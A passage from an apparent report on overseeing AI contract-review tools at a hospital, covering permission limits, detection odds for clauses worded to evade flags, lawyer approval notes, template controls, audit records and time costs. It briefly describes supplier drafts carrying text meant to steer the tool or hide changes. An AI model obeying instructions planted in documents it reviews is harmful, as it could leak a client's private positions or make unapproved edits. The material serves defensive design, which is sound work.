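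The best limit is on what the tool can do without a person. It needs to read the draft and propose edits, but not to send email, accept changes, open links in the supplier's document or alter the hospital's template. It can also summarise the supplier's changes without the hospital's private fallback positions, and if it does not have them, text in the draft cannot make it reveal them. The practitioner on Mondaq applies a simple version of this limit by locking the settings so that AI cannot change a word without permission when it proofreads.

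Regulators have used such limits too. Garfield.Law's system needs the client's approval for each step, and the SRA also made sure that it could not propose case law, which language models often make up. These limits make software less convenient. A hospital that wanted software to negotiate by itself overnight would have to give up some of these protections.

None of this stops a harsh term in plain sight that the supplier has worded to avoid a flag. For that, the hospital depends on a reader whose attention the supplier cannot predict. In the earlier example of a misleading clause, a 60% chance of detection was enough to deter a supplier with only one attempt. Suppose the tool catches half of such clauses, and a lawyer who reads the whole contract catches 40% of the rest. If the lawyer reads half of all contracts in full, and suppliers cannot tell which, the chance of detection is

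0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

or just enough. A supplier who can apologise and try again has less to fear, so contracts with a great deal at stake still need a full reading every time.

### Where to stop an error from spreading

The hospital's last good chance to stop an error is just before it sends the redline, because the supplier will respond to whatever it receives. A named lawyer should approve the redline at that point, but a signature alone is little proof that the lawyer checked it properly. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm had a written policy that lawyers must independently verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. The policy did not specify how much checking that tool and task required. Large firms have similar lapses. Sullivan & Cromwell had to apologise to a court for an incorrect AI-generated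 citation, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Definely reports that such errors have got past both partners and second reviewers at leading American firms.

An approval would be more useful if the lawyer recorded what they had read. A note such as "I read clauses 9, 14 and 31 and the definitions they use, and nobody read schedules 3 to 6" takes a minute to write. The finance director should receive that note with the summary. The words "within policy" did not prompt a question about the staffing exclusion, but this note might have.

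A clause needs separate approval before it enters a template or playbook. The lawyer who accepted the exclusion in one deal decided, at most, that it was acceptable for the hospital in that deal. Copying it into the template applies it to every future contract, so whoever does that should have to read it with those contracts in mind. Wolters Kluwer's *AI-assisted drafting* (2026), from a company that sells legal software, recommends that only senior counsel be able to change the clause libraries from which AI tools draw, while juniors may use them for drafting. This control takes little time because templates rarely change. If a senior lawyer spends an hour on a clause that will go into 200 contracts, that is 18 seconds per contract.

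Records make it possible to repair what these approvals miss. For each contract, the hospital should keep

- the version of the template and playbook
- the version of the tool and the instructions it received
- the flags, and who accepted or dismissed each one
- the source of any clause copied from another contract.

If the payroll company's system fails and the hospital discovers the exclusion, the records show that the clause came from the template and that the template came from the scheduling agreement. They also list the other 199 contracts made from the template. The lawyer can sort these by renewal date and start with the most important suppliers. A text search would also find exact copies, but it could miss reworded ones. If the fault was in one version of the tool, the hospital can run a newer version on every contract the old one reviewed.

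Definely asks for similar detail about each finding, including what the software checked, what it checked against, and where a person made a judgment. Some courts already keep part of this information about their own work. According to Williams, New York's court system keeps the prompts of judges and staff as auditable records.

Records can also mislead people who use them to measure quality. Williams points out that a high rate of acceptance at first review may mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient.

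### When checking uses up the time saved

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the more time AI saves lawyers, the more they need to verify its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. The argument draws mainly on court cases in which lawyers filed inaccurate AI-generated material. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a practitioner's point of view, objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long the work takes and devotes only one paragraph to lawyers who never go to court. It adds that lawyers have always checked drafts by other people, including juniors and partners.

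For contract review, much depends on the number of flags. If the lawyer reads everything, the tool saves time in the scheduling example only if

10 + 3 × flags + (120 − flags) < 180

which means fewer than 25 flags. With exactly 25 flags, nine of them correct, precision is 36%. Below that, the lawyer would finish sooner without the tool. If the lawyer reads only the flagged clauses, the tool saves time with up to 56 flags, but then nobody looks for its misses. Yuvaraj's paradox therefore holds for a careful lawyer with a noisy tool, and precision matters to the cost of oversight almost as much as recall matters to the client.

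Published claims about speed often leave out the review. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a report on a system of AI agents, estimates that legal assignments which take a person 12.6 hours on average take the system about ten minutes. Both times are rough, and the report notes that they exclude any review. If a lawyer needs four hours to check the result, the saving is still more than eight hours. But, as Williams argues, an omission may be found only if somebody redoes the work, and then almost no time is saved.

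According to *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a co-author of a legal AI trial, lawyers have often taken longer to review and correct AI-assisted work than to do the work themselves, particularly when they are highly skilled. The article adds that newer evidence is turning in AI's favour.

Surveys suggest that lawyers save time on particular tasks without working less. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 38% of those who used generative AI saved one to five hours a week and another 23% saved more. In Artificial Lawyer's *Using AI Means You Work the Same, or Longer* (2026), however, only 7% of 240 respondents worked less than before they had AI, while 42% worked more. Time spent checking the AI's output could explain some of the difference, as could extra work that lawyers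 took on because each task took less time. Both surveys rely on respondents' own impressions, and neither measures checking time separately.

People may stop doing even a worthwhile check if they gain nothing from it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep verifying court filings because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. A lawyer who skips the unflagged clauses in a contract saves time immediately, but faces no judge the following week, and any loss may appear years later or never. The hospital would have to create the incentive itself, for instance by rereading a few contracts each month and telling the lawyers what it found.

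Crosby may eventually drop the individual check for some work. In July 2026 its chief executive announced plans to buy professional liability insurance for its AI agents so that they can work autonomously, and said that review of every output will not be necessary in future. Artificial Lawyer reports that the firm is working with auditors on the tests its agents would have to pass, but Crosby had not named an insurer. Those tests and the insurer's price could provide useful evidence of how often unchecked contract work goes wrong. They would not help a client whose contract contains a faulty term that nobody discovers.

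### The arrangements compared

The costs in this table are for the 120-clause agreement and exclude the cost of approving the flagged clauses. The effects are rough judgments, and most assume that the lawyer works carefully.

| Arrangement | Honest misses | False alarms | Deliberate exploitation | Spread | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving flagged clauses only | Stops none | Stops many | Stops nothing that gets past the tool | Stops some needless demands | None | Fair, from court files |
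| Independent reading before the flags | May stop half | Stops many | Stops some visible terms | Stops some errors before they leave | 120 minutes | Indirect, from medicine and court files |
| Full reading of high-stakes clauses | Stops some of the costliest | Little effect | Stops some visible terms | Stops some errors before they leave | 30 minutes | Mostly arithmetic |
| Second tool on a different model | May stop half | Adds more | Stops some visible terms | Stops some errors before they leave | About 24 minutes, plus the licence | Indirect, from other tasks |
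| Quotations for every playbook rule | Stops some that a rule covers | Stops many | Little effect | Makes summaries easier to check | 25 minutes | Best available, from one trial with court files |
| Questions to engineers and managers | Stops those that depend on unwritten facts | Stops needless demands | Little effect | Stops bad demands before they leave | 15 minutes and some days' wait | Practitioners' experience |
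| Sampling unflagged clauses | Measures them but stops few | No effect | Almost none | Good at finding widely copied clauses | 7.5 minutes per contract | Long use in litigation |
| Full comparison and visible-text check | Stops accidental unmarked changes | No effect | Stops most hidden text and unmarked changes, but no visible wording | Little effect | A few minutes | Sound in principle, little testing |
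| Limits on what the tool may do | No effect | Stops automatic edits | Limits the damage | Stops unapproved edits from leaving | Less automation | Regulator's practice, little testing |
| Approval points and records | Stops few | Stops some | Little effect | Best protection for templates, and makes repair possible | A few minutes | Weak, with known failures of approval |
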